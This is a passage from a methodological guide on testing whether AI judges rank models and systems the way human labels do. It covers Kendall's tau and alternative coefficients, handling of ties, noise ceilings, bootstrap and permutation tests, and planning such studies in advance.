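Reference labels can also be too poor to rank the best methods reliably. Parry and colleagues treated their new assessors' judgements as search results and scored them against the original labels. The assessors reached about 0.81 on a common measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1, and the best current systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored above 0.81 might only have learned the original assessors' peculiarities. When systems score that high, a disagreement between the judge and the reference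 labels is no longer clear evidence that the judge is wrong.

### How much a ranking depends on the assessor

TREC has the longest record of measuring how much rankings change when different people supply the labels. In the 1990s, Ellen Voorhees at NIST worked with judgements from three assessors. By choosing one assessor at random for each topic, she could produce thousands of equally legitimate reference rankings. NIST's *Consistency* gives a mean tau of 0.938 between these rankings. Parry and colleagues list 0.890 for her work, possibly because the two figures come from different collections. For question-answering systems, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives 0.963 between rankings based on single assessors' labels.

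Modern search collections are harder to label because their queries are short and come with no description of what the user wanted. Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's study on one of them, with 43 topics, four grades of relevance and eight academics as the new assessors. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", one assessor accepted any text that placed the airport near Paris, while another rejected most texts that lacked travel details. The overlap between the original and new grades was only 0.15, but the mean tau was 0.897, or 0.879 when the new rankings used no original labels.

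These studies probably explain why so many researchers treat a tau of 0.9 as a pass mark. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, report that researchers often considered rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 "effectively equivalent" and aimed for that value when they proposed a cheaper method. The convention probably goes back to Voorhees's *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*. Her earlier results support it, because replacing one competent assessor with another already lowers tau to about 0.9, and it is unreasonable to expect a cheaper method to do better.

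But the 0.9 figure comes from search systems and their assessors, and there is little reason to expect the same value for chatbots and voters. A tau of 0.9 also means something very different for six methods than for 59. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that decisions based on such thresholds were less reliable than researchers assumed. And a judge with a tau of 0.9 may make worse mistakes than a human assessor with the same tau if all its reversed pairs involve one family of models that it favours.

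A better standard is how well people do on the same task. Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, had four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts grade the same search results, and then ranked 15 search systems. Some AI judges' rankings were closer to the ranking from the auditors' combined labels than a single auditor's ranking was. Tau exceeded 0.90 when the researchers scored the systems with measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, but the judges were less reliable with plain precision or recall. The scoring measure is therefore another choice to make in advance.

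Human rankings of good translation systems are less stable. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had professional translators score nine English–Japanese systems and a human translation on material from the 2025 WMT conference. When the same translator scored the same text twice, the scores differed by 8 to 14 points out of 100 on average, and scores from two different translators differed by 17 to 20. Rankings from random subsets of the data had an average tau of only about 0.8 with the ranking from all of it. The ranking also changed with the display. The human translation came fifth when translators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three or four side by side. A judge that disagreed with one of these rankings about third place might well agree with another.

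### Items with more than one right label

Raters sometimes disagree because an item has more than one reasonable label. A joke can reasonably count as toxic or as harmless, and asking more people won't reveal a single correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when researchers make raters pick one label anyway. People and AI judges may accept the same labels as reasonable but pick different ones. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, the usual checks selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those a better procedure selected.

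The lack of a written rule for borderline outputs can distort a ranking too. Suppose that 10% of the outputs of both A and B are clearly toxic, and another 30% of A's and 10% of B's are borderline. If people call borderline outputs harmless, A and B tie at 10%. A judge that calls them toxic puts A at 40% and B at 20%, and without a written rule we can't tell whether the judge is wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every label they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it. Researchers can then decide openly how borderline outputs count and give the judge the same rule.

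### Estimating the noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement a perfect judge could show, given the noise in the reference ranking. To estimate it, researchers split the true labels into two random halves, rank the methods with each half and correlate the two rankings. They repeat this with many splits and average the correlations.

If the judge scores the same outputs as the human raters, the choice of items affects both rankings alike, so researchers should keep all the items and split the raters. If the reference labels come from different items, they should split the items. If each output has only one label, they have to split the items either way, and the estimate may then be too low.

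Each half has only half the labels, so the correlation between halves also understates how reliable the full set is. For Pearson correlations between the methods' average scores, the Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at *r*, the reliability of the full set is 2*r* / (1 + *r*). A correlation of 0.68 between halves gives a reliability of 0.81.

The judge's scores contain noise as well, because they come from a limited number of items. The attenuation formula combines both:

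observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge's scores × reliability of the reference scores)

If the reliability is 0.90 for the judge's scores and 0.81 for the true labels, a judge whose scores would match the truth perfectly without noise would be expected to show a correlation of only √(0.90 × 0.81), or about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.77 would be about 0.90 after correcting for noise. Collecting more judge scores can raise the ceiling from 0.85 to at most √0.81 = 0.90, and raising it further requires more true labels.

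The formula assumes that the noise in the two sets of scores is independent, but this assumption fails if both sets use the same small set of items. With few methods, the reliability estimates are also so uncertain that the corrected correlation can exceed 1. Researchers should report the observed correlation alongside the corrected one.

The formula doesn't apply to tau. Researchers can instead rank the methods using half of the labels, then measure how closely the judge's ranking and the ranking from the other half each match that one. If the judge's ranking matches as closely as the other half's, the test shows no loss from using the judge in place of that many human labels.

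Comparing two halves of the ratings cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share. If most voters prefer long answers, both halves will rank wordy models too high, and so will a judge with the same preference. Researchers have to address this when they choose the raters.

### How many labels, and where to spend them

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to label more items than to label the same items repeatedly. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, the variance in quality between items is 300 and differences between raters add another 300. With 600 labels per method, one label on each of 600 items gives the method's average a standard error of 1.0 point, while three labels on each of 200 items give a standard error of 1.4 points. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result for comparisons between two outputs, which holds only for large enough budgets and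 under particular assumptions.

Some items still need several labels so that researchers can measure how much raters disagree, but the raters don't all have to label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator when each annotator labels only a few items. In simulations, its results hardly changed as the number of items each annotator labeled fell from all to one. Tasks with only two possible labels, or with few labels per item, needed more items. The test concerns individual labels, and ranking methods takes more labels because each method's average must be precise.

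Each rater should label the outputs of all the methods for a given item. If a strict rater grades one method and a lenient rater another, the difference between the raters affects the ranking. Labeling the outputs together also saves time. Zouhar and colleagues' translators needed 78 seconds per passage when they saw one translation at a time. When they saw three, they needed 54 seconds and disagreed slightly less.

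Random sampling can waste labels if most outputs are easy. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the judge's verdicts into groups and drawing a sample from each. Researchers then have to weight the groups by their true size, or the methods' averages will be wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises labelling the whole set by hand instead of using a judge if the set is small enough.

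### Fixing the plan in advance

Small decisions can change the outcome of a test. Jha tried five rules for handling split votes among the raters. Four gave identical expert and crowd rankings, and the fifth lowered tau between the two rankings to 0.47. When only the required answer format changed, one judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts on just 47% of items. A researcher who makes such choices after seeing the results can pick the ones that give the preferred answer.

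Jha had written down beforehand that if the rankings agreed closely enough, he would stop the analysis and not look for extra models that might break the agreement. Han and Kim also set their thresholds in advance, and their judges missed them, with a median kappa of 0.22 against a required 0.6. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) states that its hypothesis would be refuted if a language model checked test items as well as five people did.

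The pass mark should depend on what the judge is for. A judge that only has to discard the worst ten of 20 training recipes before human testing can reverse many pairs without doing harm. One that picks the version to release must get the top few right. A plan for either should settle the following before anyone sees the judge's scores:

- Write down the decision that the judge will inform and the smallest difference between methods that would matter for it.
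- List the methods, with their families and expected spread, and say whether any of them are related to the judge.
- Choose the items, and set aside separate ones for tuning the prompt and selecting the judge.
- Say who will supply the labels, how many outputs will get more than one, and how ties and borderline cases count.
- Fix the judge's version, prompt, output format and order of presentation, and the rule that turns its scores into a ranking.
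- Estimate the noise ceiling from a pilot set of labels. If two halves of the labels can't agree on the order of the methods that matter, collect more labels before testing any judge.
- Set the threshold relative to that ceiling, along with the number and kind of reversed pairs that the decision can tolerate.
- State what will happen if the judge fails, and what will happen if the result is too uncertain to tell.

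## Calculating the agreement and its uncertainty

Once researchers have both rankings, they need to measure how closely the two agree and estimate how much the result would change with other items or methods. Several coefficients are in common use, and the choice of coefficient can change which of two judges appears better.

### One example, several coefficients

Suppose six methods have the true scores below, and two judges score them on the same 100-point scale.

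| Method | True score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 82 | 79 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 81 |
| C | 69 | 69 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 73 | 70 |
| E | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| F | 50 | 63 | 60 |

The true order is A B C D E F. Judge 1 gives A B D C F E, and judge 2 gives B C A D E F.

*Kendall's tau* depends only on the order of each pair. Without ties, it is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

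Six methods make 15 pairs. Judge 1 reverses C–D and E–F, and judge 2 reverses A–B and A–C. Both therefore have a tau of (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that a judge puts in the right order, which is 13/15, or 0.87, for both judges. Readers can understand it without explanation. Without ties it always equals (tau + 1)/2, so it can't separate two judges that have the same tau. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, point out that the 2021 paper usually credited with introducing it to machine translation doesn't mention the connection with tau.

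*Spearman's rho* uses how far each method has moved. If *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods,

rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Judge 1 puts four methods one place off, so Σ*d*² is 4 and rho is 0.89. Judge 2 puts A two places off and B and C one place off, so Σ*d*² is 6 and rho is 0.83. Squaring the distances makes one badly misplaced method count for more than several that are slightly off.

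*Pearson's r* uses the scores themselves. For each method, take how far its true score lies from the mean true score and how far its judge score lies from the mean judge score:

r = Σ(*x* − mean *x*)(*y* − mean *y*) / √(Σ(*x* − mean *x*)² × Σ(*y* − mean *y*)²)

This gives 0.84 for judge 1 and 0.99 for judge 2. The three methods that judge 2 misorders are within three points of each other, while judge 1 ranks D above C even though C's true score is nine points higher.

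So tau doesn't distinguish between the judges, rho is higher for judge 1 and r is higher for judge 2. A group that will adopt a single method should prefer judge 1, because only judge 1 ranks A first. If the group will instead send three methods on to human testing, it should prefer judge 2, whose top three are correct, while judge 1's top three include D instead of C.

### Scores, ranks and outliers

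According to Thompson and colleagues, the organisers of the WMT metrics competition used rho from 2007 because it makes fewer assumptions about the data than r. They switched to r in 2014, partly because rho penalises swapping two nearly equal systems as much as swapping two very different ones. In 2021 they switched to pairwise accuracy because a few unusually good or bad systems had too much influence on r.

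Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show how large that influence can be, using an invented metric whose scores followed the human scores only loosely. After they added one extreme point, Pearson's r was 0.99, while tau was 0.82. In a test of judges, one broken method that every judge scores near zero can have the same effect. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) also mentions this sensitivity to outlier systems in its history of the field.

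Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, used a dataset of stories by people and by ten language models. The human stories averaged 3.76 out of 5, and the best model's averaged 2.73. They removed the human stories before calculating any correlations, because almost any metric that separated human stories from machine ones would have appeared to agree well with the ratings.

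Pearson's r can also be too low. A decisive judge, which exaggerates the differences between methods, may rank them perfectly while its scores follow a curve instead of a straight line when plotted against the ground truth. Tau is then 1, but r is lower. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag recommend reporting both coefficients when the order of the methods and the size of their differences both matter. A scatter plot of the methods will usually show why the coefficients differ.

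### When only the top matters

Tau penalizes swapping the two worst methods as much as swapping the two best. Using data from TREC, the search competition, Yilmaz and colleagues ranked the systems with labels only for the documents that some system had placed first, then compared the result with the official ranking. Tau was 0.73 overall and 0.96 among the ten worst systems, but −0.38 among the ten best, where most pairs were in reverse order. With labels for every system's top six documents, tau rose to 0.90 overall, the usual threshold for acceptable agreement, but only to 0.16 among the ten best.

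*AP correlation* is designed to catch this. For each method from second place down in the judge's ranking, researchers calculate the share of the methods above it that truly belong above it. They average these shares, double the average and subtract 1. For judge 2 in the example, B belongs above C (a share of 1), neither B nor C belongs above A (0), and all the methods above D, E and F belong there (1 each). The average is 0.80 and the AP correlation is 0.60. For judge 1, the shares are 1, 1, 2/3, 1 and 4/5, which give an AP correlation of 0.79.

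If a judge's errors are spread evenly over the ranking, AP correlation equals tau on average. A value clearly below tau, such as judge 2's 0.60 against 0.73, means the errors are near the top. AP correlation also depends on which ranking serves as the reference. Judge 2 gets 0.40 instead of 0.60 if the two rankings are swapped, so researchers should say which one they used as the reference.

*Rank-biased overlap* works even if the two lists contain different methods, for example when one leaderboard shows only its top ten and another shows a different ten. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the definition, which in slightly rearranged form is

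RBO = (1 − *p*)(*o*₁ + *p* *o*₂ + *p*² *o*₃ + …)

Here *o*₁ is 1 if the two lists have the same first method and 0 otherwise, *o*₂ is the share of their top two methods that they have in common, and so on. The *persistence* *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. RBO runs from 0 to 1, so it isn't comparable with tau.

The choice of *p* can change how good a judge looks. With *p* = 0.5, judge 1 scores 0.95 and judge 2 only 0.38, because half the weight is on first place. With *p* = 0.9, the scores are 0.96 and 0.86. (Both calculations treat the lists as identical beyond sixth place.) Researchers should choose *p* when they make the rest of the plan.

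For a group that will adopt whichever method the judge ranks first, the most direct measure is the *loss*, which is the true score of the best method minus the true score of the adopted method. It is 0 for judge 1 and 2 points for judge 2. Unlike a correlation, the loss is measured in points of true score, which the group can weigh against the cost of human labels.

Noise in the true labels inflates the loss on average, because the loss can't be negative. If two methods are equally good, each average has a standard error of one point, and the judge picks one at random, the calculated loss averages about 0.56 points although the real loss is zero. To avoid this, researchers can use half of the labels to find the best method and the other half to measure its lead over the method the judge picked.

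| Measure | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.73 | 0.73 | Researchers may compare any two methods, and every wrong pair costs about the same |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | As for tau, with readers who don't know the coefficient |
| Spearman's rho | 0.89 | 0.83 | One badly misplaced method would do more harm than several small slips |
| Pearson's r | 0.84 | 0.99 | The size of an improvement matters as well as its direction |
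| AP correlation | 0.79 | 0.60 | The choice will be among the leading methods |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.38 | The lists are cut off or contain different methods |
| Loss | 0 | 2 points | The group will adopt the judge's first choice |

### Ties between methods

Two methods rarely have exactly the same average over hundreds of items, but it happens with small test sets, rounded scores or coarse grades. Kendall's original formula, now called *tau-a*, keeps tied pairs in the denominator, so it can't reach 1 if either ranking contains a tie. *Tau-b* adjusts for this:

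tau-b = (same − opposite) / √((same + opposite + tied only by humans) × (same + opposite + tied only by the judge))

If judge 2 had given A, B and C the same score, it would have 12 pairs in the right order, none reversed and three tied. Tau-a would be 12/15, or 0.80. Tau-b would be 12/√(12 × 15), or 0.89, up from 0.73 because the judge no longer ranks the three best methods against each other. A group choosing at random among those three would lose 1.7 points on average, only a little less than with the original judge.

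Corsi and Urbano explain that tau-a, the average tau that would result from breaking all ties at random, suits comparisons with a reference ranking, while tau-b suits comparisons between two rankings of equal standing. By that reasoning, tests of a judge against true labels should use tau-a, at least when the ties are the judge's. Many studies, including Han and Kim's, report tau-b instead. The two are identical when there are no ties, so the choice matters only when a judge produces many of them.

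The worst solution is to break ties by an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order, because tied methods then appear in the same order in both rankings and the agreement looks higher than it is. Corsi and Urbano found this effect when they broke ties between search results by document number.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy treats every pair as right or wrong, even if people could barely tell the two methods apart. *Soft pairwise accuracy*, which Thompson and colleagues proposed, takes into account how certain the ranking of the two methods is under the human scores and under the judge's scores.

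For methods A and B, the calculation starts with the difference between their average human scores. For each item, a computer then swaps the two methods' scores with a probability of one half and recalculates the difference. Thompson and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that A is clearly better, a value near 1 means that B is clearly better, and 0.5 means a tie. The same procedure with the judge's scores gives a second p-value. The pair's credit is

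1 − |human p-value − judge p-value|

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. Some examples show how it differs from the ordinary version.

| Human p-value | Judge p-value | What happened | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | Both are sure and they disagree | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | They disagree over a near-tie | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | Same winner, but the judge is unsure | 1 | 0.56 |
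| 0.45 | 0.01 | Same winner, but the judge is too sure | 1 | 0.56 |

Thompson and colleagues tested soft pairwise accuracy on six WMT datasets from 2022 and 2023, each with 12 to 15 translation systems. They removed systems at random and checked how much the ranking of the automatic metrics changed. In all six datasets, the ranking changed less with soft pairwise accuracy than with ordinary pairwise accuracy. For the two strong metrics they examined, soft pairwise accuracy also had narrower confidence intervals, which stabilized with fewer labelled passages.

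The ordinary version was also too coarse. On English–German translation in 2022, it gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, and five metrics shared the same value. The soft version gave each metric a different value and, across the six datasets, yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. WMT made the soft version its official system-level measure in 2024.

Thompson and colleagues recognise that stability alone is weak evidence for a measure, because nobody knows the true order of the metrics. A formula that gave every judge 0.7 would be perfectly stable. The larger number of significant differences rules out that kind of stability, but it doesn't prove that those differences are correct.

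When a measure compares a judge's p-values with those from human labels, both should come from the same items, because p-values become more extreme as the number of items grows. If people label 300 items and the judge scores 5,000, even a flawless judge will seem overconfident. A decisive judge also loses credit on every pair that people find nearly equal, whether or not it puts the methods in the right order. That is reasonable if researchers will use the judge's significance tests to decide what to publish. If they only need the order, ordinary tau is fairer.

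A simpler alternative is to count only the pairs on which the human result is statistically significant. Han and Kim did this as well as calculating tau-b and rho, and 23 of the 33 pairs of models in their main dataset met the criterion. The drawback is that a pair just short of significance doesn't count at all.

### Ties between single outputs

Ties are a much bigger problem when researchers calculate tau on single outputs, usually by ranking the methods' outputs for each item and averaging the taus over items.

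Deutsch, Foster and Freitag examined three language pairs from WMT's 2022 data. In English–German, professional raters gave both translations the same score in 53% of translation pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Automatic metrics vary widely in how often they produce ties. GPT-4, prompted for a quality score, tied 70% of the English–German translation pairs, while Metric-X, a trained network that outputs decimal numbers, tied 0.7%.

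No standard version of tau gives a judge credit for correctly recognising a tie. Suppose the human scores for six outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets six pairs wrong by separating outputs that people scored equally. Their tau-b values are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77.

Ties can also remove items from the test. If a judge gives every output for an item the same score, tau is undefined for that item, and researchers usually leave the item out of the average. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag showed that a developer could exploit this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few broad grades. The hard items dropped out, and the average correlation rose by a wide margin. Missing items also affected the real results. The metric MaTESe had a higher tau-b than Metric-X (0.281 against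 0.270), but its average covered 773 items and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 items, Metric-X reached 0.296.

The rule for ties can determine which judge ranks first. The GPT-4 prompt came first with tau-b but 15th with an older WMT formula that counts a judge's ties as errors. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag recommend a version of pairwise accuracy that counts a tie as correct if the human scores are also tied. In the six-output example, this accuracy is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

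This version disadvantages metrics with decimal scores, because they almost never produce exact ties. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag therefore add *tie calibration*, which counts two scores as tied when their difference is below a threshold, chosen automatically to give the highest accuracy. With this adjustment, the GPT-4 prompt came sixth. But the best threshold for Chinese–English translations in 2021 didn't carry over to 2022. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, also cite later research that found such calibration unreliable. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) instead correlates the differences between pairs of scores, so that near-ties carry little weight.

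This is a reason to distrust an item-level tau from a judge that grades on a scale of 1 to 5, especially when comparing the judge with a reward model. It should not be a problem for a researcher who only wants to rank methods and has a few hundred items.

### Other items or other methods

Tau depends on which items and which methods are used, and both are sources of uncertainty. Researchers who claim only that a judge ranks these nine chatbots correctly need to consider how tau would vary with other items. If they also claim that it will rank next year's chatbots correctly, they need to consider variation across methods too.

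The *bootstrap* answers both questions by drawing new samples from the data. For items, it works as follows:

1. From the *m* items, draw *m* at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every method's true labels and judge scores for the drawn items.
3. Recalculate the averages, both rankings and tau.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the taus form the confidence interval.

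If the true labels and the judge's scores come from different items, researchers have to draw the two samples separately. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), which tests small programs as judges of search results, resamples its search topics this way for tau-b and AP correlation. The resulting intervals apply only to the search systems tested.

The same idea can show how many verdicts a comparison needs. Han and Kim repeatedly drew 25, 50 or 100 contests between two models and recorded how often the sample had the same winner as the full set of human votes.

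To account for new methods, researchers resample the methods with replacement and keep all the items, or resample both. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared these two options with resampling only the items, using three datasets of summaries with 16 to 58 systems each. They split the systems and the documents in half, calculated a 95% interval for a metric's Pearson correlation from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. Over 1,000 splits, the intervals contained that correlation 58% to 70% of the time when only the documents were resampled, 76% to 81% when only the systems were, and 82% to 98% when both were.

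They conclude that resampling both is best because it comes closest to 95%. That target is arguably too high, because the correlation in the second half also has random error. If the errors are roughly normal, even a correct interval should contain that correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both may give intervals that are slightly too wide. Resampling only the items gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard, so the choice of methods was the larger source of uncertainty.

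The resulting intervals can be very wide. For ROUGE-2, a common measure of word overlap, the interval for tau ran from 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 systems and from −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. With 16 systems, the metric could therefore misrank between 9% and 54% of pairs of systems.

### Artificial ties in the bootstrap

Drawing nine times with replacement from nine methods gives only about six different methods on average. A method drawn more than once ties with itself in both rankings, so the resampled data contain ties that the real data don't.

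With tau-a, these pairs stay in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator, so a judge with a perfect ranking averages only 8/9, or 0.89, over the resamples. If researchers count ties as agreement, the result is too high, and a judge with a pairwise accuracy of 0.75 averages 0.78. The simplest solution is to leave out every pair of a method and its own copy. Tau-b does this automatically because its formula excludes pairs tied in both rankings. *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas* (2019) compares the ordinary bootstrap for tau with a smoothed version, which produces no ties because it draws from a continuous distribution.

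Neither solution helps if the judge's ranking is perfect, because every resample of the methods then also gives a tau of 1 and the interval has no width, even with only four methods. Leaving out one method at a time is also useful. If tau changes a lot when one method is missing, the result depends mostly on that method.

A quick alternative is the Fisher interval, which needs only tau and the number of methods *n*. Deutsch, Dror and Roth give the version for tau:

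tanh(arctanh(tau) ± 1.96 × √0.437 / √(*n* − 4))

Han and Kim's two best judges each had a tau of 0.89 on nine methods, which gives a confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.96. For the two judges with a tau of 0.67, the interval is 0.22 to 0.88. These limits are rough because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth did not find in their data.

All these intervals assume that future methods will resemble the ones in the test. Shayegh and colleagues show how much this assumption can matter. They split the human verdicts on translations into adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally). The two disagreed about which system was better in 26% to 33% of pairs. Among the real WMT systems, a score for adequacy alone put 96% of pairs in the same order as the full human score, compared with 76% for fluency alone. In a set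 of synthetic systems that differed mainly in fluency, the figures were 62% and 82%. The best metric for one set of systems can therefore be the wrong one for another, and resampling within the first set would not reveal this.

### Why "better than chance" is too easy

Statistical software usually reports a p-value along with tau. It tests whether the two rankings are unrelated, and a judge can pass that test while being of little use. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives the spread of tau for unrelated rankings of *n* methods:

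standard deviation = √(2(2*n* + 5) / (9*n*(*n* − 1)))

If a judge ranked methods at random, tau would have a standard deviation of 0.35 for six methods, 0.27 for nine, 0.16 for 20 and 0.09 for 59. The tau of 0.17 that Han and Kim found for GPT-6 Luna with nine methods is therefore well within the range of chance. The normal approximation is suitable only above about ten methods. For fewer, a computer can count the possible orders. Of the 362,880 ways to order nine methods, 3.8% reverse nine pairs or fewer. A judge that gets nine of the 36 pairs wrong, for a tau of 0.5, therefore counts as significantly better than chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

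The test becomes even easier to pass with more methods. For 59 methods, a tau of 0.18 is significant, although a judge with that tau puts 41% of pairs in the wrong order. Almost any judge that can tell a good chatbot from a broken one will beat chance. The random relevance labels in the early TREC experiments also beat chance.

### Testing against a threshold

Researchers test whether the judge's tau is above the threshold in the plan, for example 0.8. They run the bootstrap, resampling either items alone or both items and methods, depending on the claim they want to make, and find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the taus. The judge passes if the 5th percentile is above 0.8 and fails if the 95th percentile is below 0.8. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the group needs more items or more methods.

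The lower confidence limit of tau should be above the threshold, not just the observed value. With the Fisher formula and 1.645 in place of 1.96 for a one-sided test, a tau of 0.89 has a lower limit of 0.73 with nine methods, 0.82 with 20 and 0.86 with 59. Han and Kim's best judges reversed only two pairs, but they would not have passed a threshold of 0.8 for new models. A group that wants to claim agreement above 0.8 for new models should plan for at least 20 methods.

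If the threshold is a share of the noise ceiling, it is uncertain too. Researchers should then recalculate the ceiling in every resample and test the difference between tau and the threshold. The same approach works for the other measures. For the loss, the judge passes if the 95th percentile is below the largest loss the group can accept.

The 36 pairs formed by nine methods aren't independent. If a judge ranks one method four places too low, that single mistake reverses four pairs. An ordinary test for proportions treats the pairs as 36 independent trials, so it makes the result look much more certain than it is.

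### Comparing two judges on the same data

Two judges that score the same methods share the same true labels and often the same difficult items, so their correlations rise and fall together, as Chhun and colleagues point out for automatic metrics. Overlapping confidence intervals therefore don't show that two judges are equally good. In Deutsch, Dror and Roth's results, nearly all the intervals overlapped, yet some metrics were significantly better than others when compared directly.

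Chhun and colleagues used the *Williams test*, which uses the three correlations between judge 1, judge 2 and the true scores. It assumes normally distributed data and has little power unless the correlations are high. Deutsch, Dror and Roth applied it to the 231 pairs of metrics for German–English translation at WMT in 2019 and found 81 significant differences. The correlations averaged about 0.9. When they shifted the average to 0.6, only three significant differences were left.

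They recommend a *permutation test* instead:

1. Rescale both judges' scores to the same mean and spread.
2. Calculate the difference between the two judges' correlations with the true scores.
3. Swap the two judges' scores at random and recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled differences larger than the real one.

The swap can apply to single outputs, whole items or whole methods. Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested swapping single outputs by comparing ROUGE-1 with a handicapped copy that used only some of the words in each summary. Swapping single outputs detected the handicap most often. At the system level, the Williams test and a bootstrap of the difference almost never detected it.

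This version can find too many differences when the judges favour different methods. Swapping single outputs turns each judge into a half-and-half mixture of the two, so the judges' biases toward particular methods mostly average out in the shuffled data but still affect the real difference. If judge 1 happens to favour a method that is truly good and judge 2 one that is truly bad, the test can give a significant result that would disappear with other methods.

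For a conclusion about new methods, it is safer to swap all of a method's scores together. With nine methods, a computer can try all 512 possible swaps. The simulations in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) support this kind of test. Swapping paired values kept tau's false alarm rate at the intended level. With small samples, the bootstrap was too conservative and missed real differences, especially when the two predictors had much in common.

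Whichever test researchers use, they have to allow for the number of judges. JuStRank's 48 judge configurations make 1,128 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 56 significant differences even if all 48 were equally good. Deutsch, Dror and Roth used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. A group that decided in advance to compare one new judge with its current judge needs only one test, so it has a much better chance of detecting a real improvement.

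## Checking agreement among methods of similar quality

A judge can reach a high tau without being able to rank methods of similar quality correctly. Tau weights every pair of methods equally, and in a varied set, one method is clearly better in most pairs. Research groups mostly need a judge for pairs that are close in quality, such as a new method and the slightly older one it is meant to replace.

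Suppose 20 methods fall into five groups of four, with large differences in quality between groups and small ones within them. A judge always ranks the groups correctly but guesses the order within each group. It correctly orders all 160 pairs of methods from different groups. Of the 30 pairs within groups, it gets 15 right and 15 wrong on average, and these cancel out in tau. The expected tau is therefore 160/190, or 0.84, and it will exceed 0.9 by luck about one time in 20. Yet the judge has only a one in four chance of ranking the best method first.

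A judge that ordered 70% of the within-group pairs correctly would be far more useful, but its expected tau would be only 0.91. The guessing judge could reach the same expected tau if researchers added four more groups of weaker methods to the test.

### Outliers

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports an extreme case in the 2019 data from WMT, the machine translation conference. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original text, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human scores for 22 English–German systems. Without the two worst systems, the correlation was −0.01, so YiSi-2 separated those two from the rest but was no use for ranking the other 20.

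Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. On Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation was −0.57 with one outlier included and 0.82 without it.

Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores alone. They subtract the median score from each system's score and divide the result by 1.483 times the scores' median distance from that median. A system is an outlier if the result is above 2.5 or below −2.5. They ignore the metric's scores because a system that is unusual only in those scores is evidence of the metric's errors. Badly overrating an outlier is also an error, so researchers should report the correlation with and without outliers.

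Tau is less sensitive to outliers than Pearson's r. Two outliers among 22 systems appear in only 41 of the 231 pairs, so a metric that ordered those pairs correctly and the other pairs at random would have an expected tau of 0.18. But removing outliers doesn't help with the 20 methods in five groups, because none of them is an outlier.

### A dispute over search evaluation

Search engine researchers have argued since 2023 about what they can conclude from a high tau. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, had GPT-3.5 regrade 10,828 search results that human assessors had labelled for TREC in 2021, which cost about $112. They then ranked the 63 submitted search systems by the new labels. Tau with the human ranking was 0.86, and the same system came first in both rankings.

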